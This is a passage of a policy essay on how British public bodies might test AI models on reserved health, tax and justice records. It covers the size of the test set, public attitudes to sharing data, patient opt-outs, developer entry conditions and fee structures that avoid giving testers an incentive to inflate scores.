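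Part of this gap concerns information that is public or could be, such as facts about local clinics, benefit rules and prescribing guidelines. A government can publish this information in a form that suits AI without opening anyone's file. Similarly, the planned legal data project could teach models more about British law while probation reports and witness statements stay closed.

Learning about patients themselves requires their records, but a test set needs very few of them. Foresight, the NHS model, trained on data from about 57 million people, so reserving 10,000 of them for testing would have removed about one person in 5,700 from training. The Dutch birth competition also suggests the loss would be small, since the register model there gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people.

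The choice is much harder where good answers are scarce. The IRS does only about 15,000 random audits a year, so a test set of 10,000 would leave a third of a year's audits for training models to detect errors. GP files reviewed by pharmacists and records of patients with rare diseases are also scarce. In all these cases, a public body could keep a smaller test set and accept a wider margin of error, or pay for more audits and reviews, which would benefit both training and testing.

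The record-holder could reserve a random sample of people for testing, along with every patient from a few GP practices to check how well models perform on records from unfamiliar doctors. It would then leave all of these people out of any data it supplied for training. A national health service would need to reserve a far smaller share of its patients than the fifth that MIDRC holds back. Researchers could still use the reserved records for ordinary statistics inside a TRE, so medical studies would not lose patients.

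After a few years, the record-holder could retire the test set and allow approved training on it. Records already used for training cannot later serve as an unseen test, which is a strong reason to reserve the test set before opening the other records to training, even for people who think training matters more.

Approved training on the open part of the records would still affect the scores. A model trained on millions of NHS files could learn how doctors abbreviate and which codes they use most, which would improve its score on the reserved files even if it had seen none of them. That improvement is real if the NHS plans to use the model. But the comparison would mislead readers who thought every developer had the same access, so the tester should publish which models were trained on NHS records.

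### What has the public been asked?

Public opinion studies suggest that many people will accept companies' use of health records under certain conditions, but they object strongly to profit. None of the studies described here appears to have asked about testing a model as distinct from training it.

The largest study, and one of the oldest, is Ipsos' *Commercial access to health data*, commissioned by the Wellcome Trust. Researchers held 16 workshops and interviewed a representative sample of 2,017 people across Great Britain in late 2015. Most accepted commercial use if there was a clear public benefit and suitable safeguards, but a core group did not want companies to have the data at all. The fieldwork took place years before ChatGPT, so the findings may not reflect how people now feel about AI companies.

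Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) describes a smaller and more recent study for the British government. Researchers held ten online focus groups and ten interviews in February and March 2025. Participants were fairly comfortable with public bodies using data and cautiously open to universities doing so, but private companies met significant opposition. Participants worried that companies would sell the data or use it only for profit. Many wanted a right to opt out. Groups this small can show people's reasons but not how common each view is.

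TREs reassured participants. One liked that the government would keep the data and was "just allowing it to be viewed". A model test could offer more protection, because the developer would not see the records.

The scenario closest to AI testing involved schools sharing educational data with technology companies to build tools that mark pupils' work. Participants disliked it, largely because they feared that the tools would replace teachers or favour wealthier schools. A health service could meet the same reaction if patients accepted the safeguards around a test but did not want AI to check prescriptions.

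Research Data Scotland's *Trust, transparency and the public good* reports similar conditions from public workshops. Participants were sceptical about companies but accepted that giving them access could be beneficial if someone vetted them and held them to the same public-good rules as other users.

There is little evidence on how people view the sharing of tax records. A review by the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that the benefits of sharing financial data are less clear to people than those of sharing health data. It cites a 2023 report by Thinks, Insight and Strategy in which people also saw more risk in sharing financial data. Card transactions caused particular concern, but those are not tax returns. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Findings on trust in sharing data*, one participant suggested that self-employed people who had not declared all their income might fear the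 information would be used against them. A tax authority running a test would have to decide in advance what to do if a model found evasion that the auditors had missed. If the authority reopened the case, the test would become an investigation, and rules for research or statistics might no longer cover the data.

There is even less evidence on justice records. The ONS review mentions 2014 research in which some participants thought that information about domestic violence was too private to leave the agency that collected it. Applying that view would rule out many court files. Victims, witnesses and people with convictions may also have different views from the general public, so a court service should ask each group separately.

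Researchers could fill the gap with a survey experiment. They would ask half the sample whether a company may train a model on their GP records, and the other half whether the NHS may test the company's model on those records without showing them to the company. The rest of the wording would be identical. They could then ask respondents whether their answer would change if the company used a good score to win customers.

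Even if testing proved more popular than training, a health service would have to keep the promises it had already made. medConfidential argues that some AI research on NHS data has bypassed patients' choices. Testers may be tempted to do the same, because patients who opt out may differ from those who don't, so leaving them out could bias the score. It would be better to report the possible bias than to override these patients' decision.

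### Who may submit a model, and who pays?

A public body should set the same entry conditions for every developer. These conditions could include declaring the model's training cutoff, disclosing any earlier access to the records and agreeing to publication of the score. Open-weight models can be tested without the developer's cooperation, so a hospital or university could nominate one. The public body might have to pay for those tests, because otherwise it would mostly test models whose developers expected them to do well.

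The main cost may be producing the answer key. If a pharmacist's time cost £50 an hour, reviewing 10,000 files at ten minutes each would cost about £83,000. Divided among 20 models, that is just over £4,000 each, before the costs of computing, security and staff. That amount is small for a leading AI company but could deter a university team.

The EU's health regulation would allow this kind of fee. Fees must be transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate to the cost of making the data available. Countries may charge public bodies, university researchers and very small companies less. The organisation that supplied the records can also recover its own costs.

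British hospitals have more freedom to negotiate. Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026) present guidance from a group of northern English hospital trusts on company requests, including those to validate products, in *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*. They say that no published guidance on costing such work existed in mid-2025, so hospitals risked charging too little. They set no prices, but distinguish the cost of a project from the value of the data, which can be higher. Johnson and Refsum also favour fees that vary between kinds of user.

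Charging for value makes more sense for training than for testing. A company that trains a model on NHS records uses them to build a product, and patients could reasonably expect a share of the income. Some participants in the Ipsos focus groups suggested that the government could sell anonymised data to help pay for public services. A company that only tests its model on the records gets just a score, though a good score could greatly increase its sales.

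Sharing in those sales would give the tester a reason to award high scores. A health service that earned 1% of a model's revenue would lose money by reporting that the model missed dangerous prescriptions. Large fees for each test could have a similar effect, since the tester would depend on developers coming back. The safest arrangement is a fixed fee that covers costs and is paid before the test, regardless of the result, with no option to buy extra attempts. If the government wants a share of the commercial benefit, a department with no say in the scores can negotiate one when the government licenses data for training or buys the finished model.
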